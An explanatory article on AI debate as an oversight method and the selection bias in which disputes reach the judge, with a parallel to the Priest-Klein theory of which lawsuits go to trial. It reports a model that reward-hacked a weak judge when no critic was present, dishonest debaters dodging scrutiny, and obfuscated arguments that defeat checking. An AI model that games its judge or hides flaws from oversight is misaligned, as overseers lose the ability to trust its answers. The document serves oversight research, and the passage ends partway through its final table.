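# Selection bias in which disputes reach the judge in AI debate

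## AI debate and the questions its judge never sees

AI debate is a method of supervising AI systems in which two systems argue over the answer to a question and a judge decides which one is right. The judge may be a person or an AI model weaker than the debaters. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train systems on questions that people cannot check unaided. Researchers have since tried it with human and AI judges and have begun to use it in training.

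Many versions of AI debate call on the judge only when the debaters disagree. This saves effort, but the questions the judge decides may differ systematically from the rest, for instance by being harder or more ambiguous. Anyone who measures the judge's performance on those questions and applies the result to all questions makes an error called selection bias.

### Why use a debate at all

Much of current AI training relies on people rating a model's answers, and it pushes the model toward the answers they rate well. Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how well people can supervise them. People can demonstrate some tasks. They cannot perform others, such as a simulated robot's backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. In still harder tasks, an answer may have a flaw too subtle for a person to find, so a high rating shows only that the answer looked right.

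Debate adds a second system with an incentive to find the flaw. The method depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that, in a debate, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They leave this claim to be tested by experiment.

One of their examples, with numbers added, shows how this could help a weak judge. A debater called Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a million. The judge has no time to count them. Alice must also say how many are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one of the halves is wrong too, and her opponent Bob points to that half. Alice then splits that half again. After about twenty splits, the dispute has shrunk to whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

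Irving and colleagues state the general result in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge limited to fast computation can solve problems in the class P without help, and can check those in NP if one helper supplies the evidence. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a modest amount of memory, however long the computation takes. PSPACE is believed to be far larger than NP. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and do not expect real systems to reach it.

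Debate is also part of plans for much more capable systems. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, outlines how a developer might argue that an AI research agent will not sabotage the work of the company that runs it. In that argument, debate training teaches the agent to be honest.

### One round, from question to reward

The basic game of 2018 has five steps:

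1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. Each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Game theorists call such a game zero-sum.

Irving and colleagues illustrate AI debate with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who had never thought about passports can now choose. A debater with nothing left to add resigns.

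Debate training turns the judge's verdict into a numerical reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google Gemini model this way on competition-style mathematics. The model writes a solution as Alice and criticises it as Bob. A weaker model then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six votes go to Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. Training makes higher-reward behaviour more frequent in each role.

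This doesn't use the answer key, so the judge's errors go directly into the reward. When Kenton and colleagues removed Bob, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him.

Irving and colleagues note that once training is over, a user doesn't have to run the whole debate and can take the answer after the second step. The judge's verdicts matter because they are used to train the debater that gives this answer.

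### The judge and the consultant

All of this assumes a judge who can follow an argument. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that nobody knew whether people are good enough at it. They suspected that debate works as an amplifier, so that a judge who changes their mind when someone exposes their bias would end up less biased, while a judge who enjoys hearing their bias confirmed would end up more biased. A threshold of ability might separate the two cases, though they called this an intuition and did not know which side people fall on.

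They proposed experiments with human debaters because the language models of 2019 could not debate. In one of their own informal trials, a debate about theoretical computer science, a lay judge sided with the liar after misunderstanding the question, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. In a second debate, they let the judge ask questions along the way.

Language models can now debate, but the human side remains an open problem. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), where Buhl and colleagues did their work, still lists good human input among the things debate needs to succeed.

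To find out what the opponent contributes, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues to the judge unopposed. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) established this comparison. Experimenters usually tell the consultant which answer to defend, and that answer is wrong half the time.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate and consultancy with human judges on little-known scientific and technical subjects. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read the arguments and chose again. Debate raised the share of correct choices from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. The starting figures were low partly because the experimenters arranged for about half of the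 judges to begin with a false belief about the subject. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Consultancy with an imposed answer may be too easy for debate to beat, since the consultant must often defend an answer it would never have given. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, therefore let the consultant defend its own solution. Debate still helped the judge in three of five model pairings, and in those three the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

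### All questions, disputed questions and judged questions

Suppose a developer has 1,000 questions and calls on the judge only when the two debaters disagree. The debaters give the same answer to 800 questions (the agreed questions) and different answers to the other 200 (the disputed questions). Because human time is expensive, the developer pays for verdicts on only 150 of the disputed questions (the judged questions).

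If the judge gets 90 of the 150 right, its accuracy on those questions is 60%. Whether that figure also holds for the remaining 50 disputes depends on how the developer picked the 150. It may be badly wrong for the 800. Many of those are probably easy, and the judge would have done better on them. On others, both debaters may make the same mistake, leaving the judge no objection to consider.

In tennis, for example, a player who doubts a line call can ask for an electronic review under the challenge system. Hardly anyone challenges a ball that lands a metre out, so the reviewed calls are not a representative sample of all the calls in the match. If a third of the reviewed calls turn out to be wrong, that does not mean the line judges get a third of all calls wrong, even though the reviews themselves are accurate.

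In AI debate, the share of questions that the judge never sees could be very large. Irving and Askell remark that if telling the truth is the winning strategy, strong debaters will often tie, since whoever disagrees with a true statement loses. By this reasoning, fewer disputes reach the judge as the method works better.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a filtered sample in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. They gave expert-level exam questions to pairs of strong models and kept only the 620 cases in which the two disagreed and exactly one was right. In a standard debate over these questions, weak AI judges picked the correct answer 49.2% of the time on average. The filter makes sense for the study's aim of comparing ways to settle disagreements. But the 49.2% applies only to contested questions where one of the two models had the right answer, not to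 the whole exam. A developer without an answer key could not assemble the same sample.

The amount of bias depends on the exact rules of the debate. Bias arises when the rules let the debaters agree and then skip the verdict. Kenton and colleagues have their judge rule on every solution, so whether the debaters disagree doesn't affect which ones the judge sees. Carro and colleagues assign the sides, so every question is disputed. Even the 2018 game, read literally, has the judge pick a winner when both answers are the same.

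### The parallel with lawsuits

Courts have the same problem, and legal scholars have worked on it for four decades. About two-thirds of lawsuits in the United States settle, according to what Klerman and Lee consider the best available estimate (*The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, 2025). Judges dispose of many others on motions before trial. In much of the rest of the world the settlement rate is 20% or lower. In 1984 George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that the disputes that go to trial are not a random sample of all disputes, a claim now called the trial selection hypothesis. Klerman and Lee find that nearly all later models and most of the data support it. Priest and Klein's more famous prediction, that under certain conditions plaintiffs will win about half of all trials regardless of the legal standard, has held up less well.

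Irving and colleagues saw from the start that AI debate resembles a courtroom, and thought AI researchers could learn from studying when legal argument reaches the truth. They also noted that the parties to a lawsuit come with opposed positions, whereas a debater in the basic game may choose what to argue for, including the same thing as its opponent. No known study has tested the legal theory directly on AI debate. Applying it there relies on an analogy that may fail because debaters can choose their positions.

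### Two meanings of "fifty-fifty"

The famous legal prediction concerns the win rate, the share of judged disputes that a given side wins. It is easy to mistake for a statement about judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the truth. Take 100 disputes in which debater A is right 50 times and debater B is right 50 times:

| How the judge decides | A's win rate | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
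| Always finds the truth | 50% | 100% |
| Always picks the wrong side | 50% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | about 50% | about 50% |
| Always picks A | 100% | 50% |

AI debaters could win equally often whether the judge is always right or only guessing. In the model behind the legal prediction, the court never misapplies the law, but plaintiffs still win about half the time because of which cases reach it.

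The honest side's win rate equals the judge's accuracy when the experimenters assign one side to argue for the truth and the other for a falsehood. Irving and colleagues did this in their first experiment, where one program argued for the correct label of a handwritten digit and another for a false one. The judge, a simple image classifier, saw only six pixels of each image. It identified 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were random and sided with the honest program on 88.9% when the debaters chose them. The 88.9% covers every image in the test set because a program argued for a false label on every image.

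Outside such experiments, nobody can label the sides in advance. The 49.2% accuracy that Jiang and colleagues report does not show how often either model won. On average, the stronger model of each pair was right in 64.6% of the disputes. A judge who always sided with that model would therefore have had an accuracy well above 49.2%, and the weaker model would never have won.

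## Where questions drop out before judgment

A question can drop out of a debate at several points before the judge rules on it. The two debaters may give the same answer at the outset, or one may concede partway through. Even when the judge reaches a verdict, the debaters may have presented only a small part of the original question. The rules of each version of debate determine which of these outcomes are possible and who controls them.

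### Both debaters give the same answer

The basic game of 2018 allows both debaters to give the same answer, but a verdict between identical answers can't show whether the answer is right. Researchers proposed other ways to handle such rounds on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research, after abramdemski asked *How should AI debate be judged?* (2020). Vojta Kovarik suggested calling the round a draw, and Vanessa Kosoy suggested having the judge toss a coin. Rohin Shah proposed discarding the round, after which the debaters would either try the same question again or move on to a new one.

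When debaters give the same answer to a question, they can keep trying until their answers differ. If they move on instead, the question is dropped and nobody finds out whether the shared answer was right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) describes a training method with a similar filter. A model answers each question several times, and the method drops any question on which all the answers earn the same score.

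abramdemski had assumed a different rule, under which a tie goes to whoever answered first. Suppose that is Alice. Bob gains nothing by agreeing with her, and if she has already given the best answer, his best hope is a plausible lie. This turns every question into a disputed question. But a judge who knows the order can guess that Bob is usually wrong, and may pay less attention to the arguments. abramdemski's remedy was to hide the order from the judge, though the debaters might still find ways to reveal it.

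Discarding agreed questions also requires deciding when two answers are the same. This is trivial for multiple-choice questions but not for open ones. In the vacation example, "Alaska" and "a cruise from Seattle to Juneau" might be one answer or two. Shah would leave the comparison to a person or an automated model. Real disputes get discarded if the comparison is too loose, and the judge spends time on differences of wording if it is too strict.

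### Who chooses the sides

Developers can prevent agreement by assigning one debater to defend answer A and the other to defend answer B, whatever either would have said unprompted. No question drops out, but if one answer is right, a debater has to argue for the wrong one. Irving and colleagues considered it an advantage of their own game that no debater has to lie, because this avoids deliberately training a system to deceive. For experiments with people, however, they recommended assigning sides at random, since two human debaters might otherwise both choose to be honest.

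In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested a compromise they call open debate. One debater, the protagonist, defends the answer the model gives when asked directly. Its opponent automatically gets the other answer, so the debaters still disagree on every question.

The study used 128 two-choice questions from each of nine sets. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models of equal or lesser strength judged. The protagonist chose the right answer on 88% of questions about an article that the judge could not read, on 84% of text questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters, and on 71% of questions with images.

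Kenton and colleagues compared open debate with open consultancy, in which a lone consultant defends the answer it prefers. Judges found the consultant equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they followed the protagonist less readily. They were slightly less accurate when the protagonist was right, but much more accurate when it was wrong.

But overall accuracy did not improve. On the article questions, judges were more accurate with the consultant alone. On the others, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with either method, while weaker judges did better with the consultant. Because the protagonist is usually right, a small loss on the many questions it gets right can cancel a large gain on the few it gets wrong. Kenton and colleagues still think debate has an advantage for training, where they care most about whether a weak judge notices a stronger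 model's mistakes.

The consultancy results also contain a selection effect. To study open consultancy, Kenton and colleagues reused the consultancies with assigned answers, keeping only those in which the assigned answer matched the model's own choice. Consultants defending a wrong answer fooled the judge more often in this subset than in the full set. Every consultant had the same instructions, so the difference must come from which cases the filter kept. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the questions a model gets wrong by itself are harder than average, whereas an assigned answer does not depend on difficulty.

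In a version left for later work, both debaters choose freely and may pick the same answer. If the debaters were copies of one model and always chose its preferred answer, they would never disagree. If the judge ruled only on disputes, 1,000 article questions would then produce no verdicts and about 120 unnoticed errors, and 1,000 image questions would produce about 290 errors. Real copies sometimes answer differently, so a few disputes would remain.

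### Giving up partway

A debater can also abandon a dispute after it has begun. In the 2018 game, a debater resigns once it no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind. If Bob has no reply about the passport, the vacation debate ends. Because resigning depends on what the debater expects of the judge, a debater with a true answer that this judge would never accept has as much reason to resign as a debater with a false one.

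Single claims can drop out in the same way while the debate continues. Irving and colleagues built a game in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue over which it is. The judge cannot see the photograph. The debaters may describe it however they like, but each can reveal only one pixel per game. Suppose one debater, Alice, says a certain spot is green. If that is false, her opponent, Bob, can reveal the pixel and win. If he doesn't, the judge can assume the spot is green.

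The judge can accept many claims about the picture after checking only one or two, because Bob would be expected to dispute the false ones. In informal games, Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie. But Bob's silence is good evidence because he can see the whole picture and because revealing a pixel settles any dispute about it, and few real questions have both features.

Questions could also drop out if debaters can block certain claims on which people are likely to be systematically wrong, as UK AISI has suggested. This might keep bad verdicts out of training. It would also remove the questions on which the judge does worst, so the judge's accuracy would be higher on the judged questions than on all questions.

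### One subclaim stands for the whole question

Long arguments pose a different problem, because a judge may lack the time or knowledge to follow them. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe how they dealt with this at OpenAI in late 2019. They had people debate tricky physics problems before a lay judge. In free-form debates, the dishonest debater dodged questions and steered the conversation away from weak points. They therefore adopted rules that force the debaters to narrow the dispute:

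1. Each debater supports a position with two to four short claims.
2. Each raises objections to the other's argument.
3. A debater who faces an objection either cedes it, which adds it to that debater's own argument, or challenges it.
4. One of the challenged objections becomes the topic of a new round.
5. When no challenged objection remains, or the debate reaches its limit on rounds, the judge decides the last round. Whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

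Barnes and colleagues did not settle who should pick the objection in step 4, so to be cautious they let the dishonest debater pick it. The judge can read the earlier rounds for context but does not rule on them. Christiano summed up the principle in the 2020 forum discussion, saying that if a debate about X leads to a disagreement about Y, the judge rules only on Y and ignores the disagreement about X.

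Suppose Alice and Bob debate the sum of eight numbers: 7, 3, 9, 4, 6, 8, 2 and 5. The correct sum is 44. The judge can add only two numbers at a time, so the debaters keep splitting the list in half.

| Sum | Alice | Bob | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight numbers | 46 | 44 | Disputed, but the judge does not rule on it |
| First four | 23 | 23 | Agreed, so nobody checks it |
| Last four | 23 | 21 | Disputed, but the judge does not rule on it |
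| 6 + 8 | 14 | 14 | Agreed, so nobody checks it |
| 2 + 5 | 9 | 7 | The judge rules for Bob |
| 7 + 3 and 9 + 4 | – | – | Nobody mentions them |

The judge rules on one of the seven sums, and that ruling decides the debate. For a list of 1,024 numbers, there would be 1,023 sums, and the judge would still rule on only one. The debaters would dispute nine larger sums along the way, agree on another nine, and never discuss the remaining 1,004. The method is meant to reduce the judge's work in this way, and it works well if at least one debater adds correctly.

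Now suppose both debaters think the first four numbers add up to 24 instead of 23. Alice's total becomes 47 and Bob's becomes 45. They still disagree only about 2 + 5, and the judge still rules correctly for Bob. Bob's total is wrong, so the debate gives a false answer to the original question even though the judge's accuracy on the judged subclaims is 100%.

Christiano also described a then-unpublished revision of the rules in which the debaters return to X after settling Y. They can then make new arguments, and a debater who made an untenable claim about X is penalized. This returns more of the question to the judge, but it wouldn't expose a mistake that both debaters share.

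Splitting an argument into steps can also hide an error that shows only when the steps are compared. In one of the OpenAI debates, a debater argued that when trapped air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases and so the water spills over. The displacement does increase if "the iceberg" means only the ice. But the water spills over only if the displacement of ice and air together increases, and it doesn't. The debater could defend either step by switching meanings, and the judge would see only the step under attack.

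Barnes and colleagues responded with cross-examination, which lets a debater question an earlier copy of the opponent that did not yet know which step would be attacked. If the answers are inconsistent, the debater can show them to the judge. UK AISI warns that without this safeguard, such shifts in meaning may go unnoticed when human judges see only the final subclaims.

### What silence can prove

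These methods rely on claims that nobody attacked. Under Christiano's rule for judges, the weight a judge gives such a claim depends on how much debate remains. If there is room for N more steps and nobody challenges a claim, the judge should assume that the debater who made it could have defended it in a debate of N steps. If no steps remain, the lack of a challenge is not evidence for the claim, and the judge should make a best guess from what the debaters said.

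The OpenAI judges received similar instructions. If a round ended early because the debaters had ceded every objection, judges were told to assume that those objections were probably good and that no other obvious objection would have succeeded. They were also told to assume that one debater was perfectly honest, so anything both debaters accepted was true.

Barnes and colleagues knew that this assumption could fail, but they defended it with an argument about incentives. If honesty works better than any dishonest strategy against an honest opponent, then the best way to play is to be honest, and it doesn't matter how the judge handles a debate between two liars. That argument applies to debaters who already play well, but debaters still in training may both be wrong, and Barnes and colleagues said they had not fully worked out the assumption's effects in that case.

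Christiano also cautioned that the rule doesn't hold at the start of training. Even at the end, in Christiano's view, silence shows only that neither debater expects to gain much by challenging. Christiano described what a judge can infer from that about the truth as "basically the open research question."

A false claim can go unchallenged because nobody can find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with prime numbers. Alice says a huge number is prime because it has no factor in any of several ranges, which together cover all the possibilities. In fact it is the product of two large primes. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, so he knows a factor exists, but there is no known fast way to find it. He has to guess which range to challenge, Alice splits that range into smaller ones,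 and he has to guess again. He will probably end up at a range with no factor and lose. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

As abramdemski pointed out, debaters who know when the debate will end can save an indefensible claim for their last statement. One step earlier, they can make a claim that would take two steps to refute, and so on back through the debate. abramdemski proposed ending debates at random moments, so that every statement faces the same expected scrutiny. Christiano thought his rule already dealt with this, since a judge should give a late claim little credit unless it is self-evident.

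### Choosing the one claim a human checks

Theorists have designed protocols that provably need only a little human judgment, under stated assumptions. The protocols differ in who chooses the claim that a human checks.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the opponent chooses which step, if any, is judged. Debater A carries out a task and writes down every step, and debater B can stop the debate at any step that looks wrong. In one example, the task is to review research on whether caffeine helps students learn. A has to exclude studies with clear flaws, and estimates that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in a certain study. If B objects, human raters look at that study. A wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%, and otherwise B wins.

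If B never objects, A's final answer is accepted without a human checking any of it. After training, humans no longer judge any part of the debate, and users trust A's answer as long as B raises no objection. The advantage is that the number of human judgments need not grow with the length of the task, provided the result isn't too sensitive to small changes in those judgments. But A must write out an argument that a person could in principle check from beginning to end, and that argument may be impossibly long.

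Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, avoids writing everything out. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then picks a subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right. In the prime-number example, Bob no longer has to find the factor. He can express some doubt about every range, and Alice can't show that any particular estimate is unreasonable.

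A human answers a question only in the last round. Before that, Alice scores points when Bob's estimates are inconsistent. If Bob gives a claim a 30% chance of being true, but his estimates for its subclaims imply 80%, Alice gains by saying that 30% was too low. The stakes rise each round, so the human's answer can outweigh everything before it. But if Alice says that Bob's last estimate is about right, the human's answer has no effect on the score.

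Bob's tactic of doubting everything also works against some true claims. If an argument fails whenever any one of its many parts fails, a little doubt about each part is enough to defeat it. An honest Alice can therefore count on winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities have little effect on the conclusion. If she has no stable argument, the protocol rejects her answer even when it is right, so it filters questions by the kind of argument available for them. A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier, incorrect definition of stability.

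*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a later protocol in which Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob first checks whether a few false subclaims could overturn her conclusion too easily. If so, she loses. Otherwise he draws one subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of her argument. They repeat this until the subclaim is simple enough for a human to judge.

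Suppose Alice says that most of 99 published papers support a conclusion, and lists 66 that do. If there is no majority, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 entries are false. If Bob checks one entry at random, he has about a one in four chance of finding a false one. If Alice had listed only 50 papers, a single false entry could have overturned the majority, and Bob's chance of finding it could have been as low as one in 50. In that case, he can reject the argument as too fragile.

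Each extra level of splitting lowers the chance that a run catches a false answer. With a one in four chance at each of three levels, a single run catches it with probability 1/64, so it takes about 190 runs to have a 95% chance of catching it. That is still far less work than checking everything, which would take 970,299 human judgments if Alice made 99 subclaims at every level. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better without further assumptions about how human judgment works.

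This protocol does check questions on which the debaters agree. Bob draws a subclaim even if he believes everything Alice said, and a human rules on the last subclaim. Its guarantee also covers every individual question, whereas prover-estimator debate limits errors only on average over a set of questions. With an average error rate of 2% on 1,000 questions, all 20 errors could fall among the 100 hardest.

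### Protocols that judge everything

Some protocols have no filter of this kind. In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training runs, the judge ruled on every solution, with or without a critic. It did so even when they told the critic to confirm correct solutions and attack only serious flaws, so that solver and critic could agree. Because only the final answer counted, a solution could win despite faulty steps.

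*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) analyses a protocol in which one debater proposes a yes-or-no answer, the other always argues against it, and the judge rules every time. No question drops out before judgment, but the judge can still make mistakes. The paper proves that in some cases a few wrong verdicts cause several times as many mistakes in what the debaters learn.

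Even when every debate gets a verdict, the verdict may not come from a human. Irving and colleagues expected human time to be too scarce to judge every debate, so they proposed training a model to predict human verdicts and judge most debates. Developers can measure how well the model predicts those verdicts by having it and humans judge the same debates.

| Protocol | Who decides what the judge rules on | Does the judge check agreed questions? |
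|---|---|---|
| Basic game of 2018 (Irving and colleagues) | The debaters, since either can resign | The judge picks a winner, but this doesn't test a shared answer |
| Discarding same-answer rounds (Shah's proposal) | The debaters, by giving different answers | No |
| Assigned sides (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) | The experimenters | There are none |
| Open debate (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) | The experimenters; the protagonist chooses only its own side | There are none |
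| OpenAI rules of 2019 (Barnes and colleagues) | The debaters, by challenging objections; the dishonest one picks which to pursue | No, the judge takes agreed subclaims as true |
| Doubly-efficient debate (Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2023) | The opponent, by objecting to a step | No |
| Prover-estimator debate (Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2025) | The prover | One subclaim, which affects the score only if the prover disputes the estimate |
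| Instance-optimal protocol (Li and colleagues) | Chance, with calculated probabilities | Yes, one random subclaim per run |
| Solver and critic (Kenton and colleagues, 2026) | Nobody; the judge rules on every solution | Yes |
| Solver without a critic (Kenton and colleagues, 2026) | Nobody; the judge rules on every solution | Yes, though no opponent exists to agree or disagree |
| Learning via debate (Lechner and colleagues) | Nobody; the judge rules in every round | There are none, since one debater always objects |

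## Why some disputes go to trial and others settle

In some versions of AI debate, the judge never sees a question on which the debaters agree. In a lawsuit, the opponents can keep even a real dispute from the judge by settling it. Settling saves both sides much of the expense of a trial, so economists of law have asked why anyone goes to trial. One answer is that the two sides make different guesses about who would win. Another is that one side knows something the other does not. These answers lead to different predictions about which disputes reach the court and who wins them.

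### When a settlement is possible

*Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Klerman, Lee and Liu, 2018) uses the example of a driver who causes an accident on a road with a speed limit of 30 miles per hour. She is liable if she was speeding. Suppose the injured person, the plaintiff, claims $100,000. Each side would pay $20,000 for a trial or $5,000 to negotiate a settlement.

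The plaintiff thinks the chance of winning is 50%, so a trial is worth $50,000 minus $20,000 in costs, or $30,000. Negotiating costs each side $5,000, so the plaintiff needs a settlement of at least $35,000 to match that. The driver, who is the defendant, thinks the plaintiff's chance is only 16%. She expects a trial to cost her $16,000 in damages and $20,000 in costs, so she will pay up to $31,000 to settle. They go to trial because the most she will pay is less than the least the plaintiff will accept.

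The general rule needs a few symbols:

- J is the amount the defendant pays if the plaintiff wins.
- Pp is the plaintiff's estimate of the chance that the plaintiff wins. Pd is the defendant's estimate of the same chance.
- Cp and Cd are the two sides' trial costs, and C is their total.
- Sp and Sd are the two sides' settlement costs, and S is their total.

The plaintiff will accept no less than PpJ − Cp + Sp, and the defendant will pay no more than PdJ + Cd − Sd. They go to trial if the plaintiff's minimum is higher than the defendant's maximum, which simplifies to:

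Pp − Pd > (C − S)/J

In the example, the right-hand side is $30,000 divided by $100,000, or 30%. The case goes to trial only if the plaintiff rates its own chance of winning more than 30 percentage points higher than the defendant does. Two sides who agree on the odds always settle, even if both are badly wrong.

William Landes, Richard Posner and John Gould developed this condition in the early 1970s. If no sum suits both sides, the dispute is certain to go to trial. The condition is a complete rule only if the two sides also settle whenever some sum would suit both. Real negotiators sometimes fail to do so because they can't agree on how to divide the savings from avoiding a trial.

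### From the facts of a case to the odds

Landes, Posner and Gould started from the two probabilities without explaining where they come from. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, derived them from the facts of the case. Their model has five steps:

1. Each dispute is a point y on a line. Here, y is the driver's true speed.
2. The decision standard is another point, y*, here 30 mph. The plaintiff wins if y is at or above y*, and the defendant wins if it is below.
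3. Both sides know y*, but neither knows y. The plaintiff's estimate is y plus a random error, and the defendant's estimate is y plus a separate random error. Both errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve centred on zero, with the same standard deviation σ (sigma). If σ is 5 mph, about two-thirds of estimates are within 5 mph of the truth.
4. Each side knows how large its errors tend to be and works out the chance that the true speed is at or above the standard. This gives Pp and Pd.
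5. The dispute goes to trial if Pp − Pd exceeds (C − S)/J.

Because of step 4, the same gap between the two sides' estimates produces a larger disagreement about the plaintiff's chance of winning in a close case than in a clear one. In an example from Klerman and Lee, the plaintiff's estimate is exactly on the standard and the defendant's is one σ below it. The plaintiff puts the plaintiff's chance of winning at 50% and the defendant puts it at 16%, a difference of 34 points. If both estimates are two σ lower, the chances are about 2% and 0.1%, a difference of 2 points.

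The table applies the same calculation to the driver, with σ at 5 mph and the two estimates always 5 mph apart:

| Plaintiff's estimate | Defendant's estimate | Pp | Pd | Difference | Result if the threshold is 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 mph | 40 mph | 99.9% | 97.7% | 2 points | Settlement |
| 40 mph | 35 mph | 97.7% | 84.1% | 14 points | Settlement |
| 35 mph | 30 mph | 84.1% | 50.0% | 34 points | Trial |
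| 30 mph | 25 mph | 50.0% | 15.9% | 34 points | Trial |
| 25 mph | 20 mph | 15.9% | 2.3% | 14 points | Settlement |
| 20 mph | 15 mph | 2.3% | 0.1% | 2 points | Settlement |

In the top row, the plaintiff wants at least $85,000 and the driver will pay up to about $113,000, so both would accept a settlement between those amounts.

Both sides' estimates tend to fall near the true speed, so the true speed largely determines whether a trial is likely. Klerman and colleagues describe a driver who was going 50 mph. Even if each side errs by 5 mph in its own favour, the plaintiff estimates 55 and the driver 45, and both expect her to lose. If she was going 30 mph, the same errors give estimates of 35 and 25, and each side expects to win.

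A trial still requires both sides to be optimistic. In half of all disputes the errors go the other way, so the defendant is more worried than the plaintiff and the two sides settle, however close the case is. Even a driver who was going exactly 30 mph therefore goes to trial less than half the time.

Most other models of litigation describe a case by its probability of success instead of by its facts. Klerman and Lee suggest that Priest and Klein instead used a line without end points so that errors in estimates could not produce impossible values. If the true probability is 98% and estimates are often off by 5 points in either direction, some estimates would be above 100%.

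### Why the win rate approaches one half

Lee and Klerman (2016), in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, calculate the chance of a trial for every value of y. The chance is highest at the standard and falls off equally on both sides, so a driver who was 2 mph over the limit is as likely to go to trial as one who was 2 mph under it. The peak narrows as σ shrinks. If both sides can estimate speed to within a fraction of a mile per hour, they disagree only about drivers who were almost exactly at the limit.

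A simplified version shows what this does to the win rate. Suppose the speeds in all disputes follow a normal curve centred on 25 mph with a standard deviation of 5. Plaintiffs would win 16% of cases if every dispute went to trial. Now suppose that only disputes within a certain distance of the limit go to trial and all the others settle:

| Disputes that go to trial | Share of all disputes | Plaintiff win rate | Court accuracy |
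|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 16% | 100% |
| Within 5 mph of the limit | 48% | 28% | 100% |
| Within 1 mph | 10% | 45% | 100% |
| Within 0.1 mph | 1% | 49.5% | 100% |

Careful drivers far outnumber speeding ones in this population, but the numbers driving just below and just above 30 mph are nearly equal. The narrower the range of speeds around 30 mph that leads to trial, the closer each side comes to winning half the verdicts.

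Lee and Klerman's proof follows the same idea. They measure each dispute's distance from the standard in units of the parties' error, z = (y − y*)/σ. The chance of a trial then depends only on z and can be written Π(z). If g(y) describes how common disputes of each kind are, the plaintiff win rate W is:

W = [∫ from 0 to ∞ of Π(z) g(y* + σz) dz] ÷ [∫ from −∞ to ∞ of Π(z) g(y* + σz) dz]

The numerator counts the trials that plaintiffs win, and the denominator counts all trials. As σ approaches zero, g(y* + σz) approaches the constant g(y*) in both, so it cancels. That leaves the area under the right half of a symmetric curve divided by the area under the whole curve, which is one half.

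The win rate approaches 50% only if disputes are about equally common just below and just above the standard. If many drivers deliberately stayed just under the speed limit, so that three times as many disputes fell just below it as just above, the win rate would approach 25%. Lee and Klerman rule this out by assuming that the density of disputes, g, has no jump at the standard, y*.

If σ is exactly zero, both sides know who would win, so nobody goes to trial. The 50% figure is therefore a limit, and every real set of trials is some distance from it.

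### A court that is never wrong

The table's last column stays at 100% because the court in the Priest-Klein model sees the driver's true speed and never misapplies the standard. Judge accuracy is an assumption of the model, so the win rate can't be evidence for or against it.

In the model, as the parties' predictions improve, the win rate moves toward one half, but the court's accuracy stays the same.

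### Five hypotheses and their fate

Klerman and Lee draw five hypotheses from Priest and Klein's 1984 article. Nobody proved any of them for three decades, partly because Priest and Klein relied on graphs and simulations, and partly because the win rate involves difficult triple integrals. Lee and Klerman supplied the proofs in 2016.

| Hypothesis | Claim | What the mathematics shows |
|---|---|---|
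| Trial selection | Disputes that reach trial are not a random sample of all disputes | True |
| Fifty-percent limit | The plaintiff win rate approaches one half as the parties' predictions become exact, if stakes are equal | True |
| Fifty-percent bias | The win rate at trial is closer to one half than it would be if every dispute went to trial | True if predictions are accurate enough, otherwise only sometimes |
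| Asymmetric stakes | The side with more at stake wins more than half of the trials | True in the limit |
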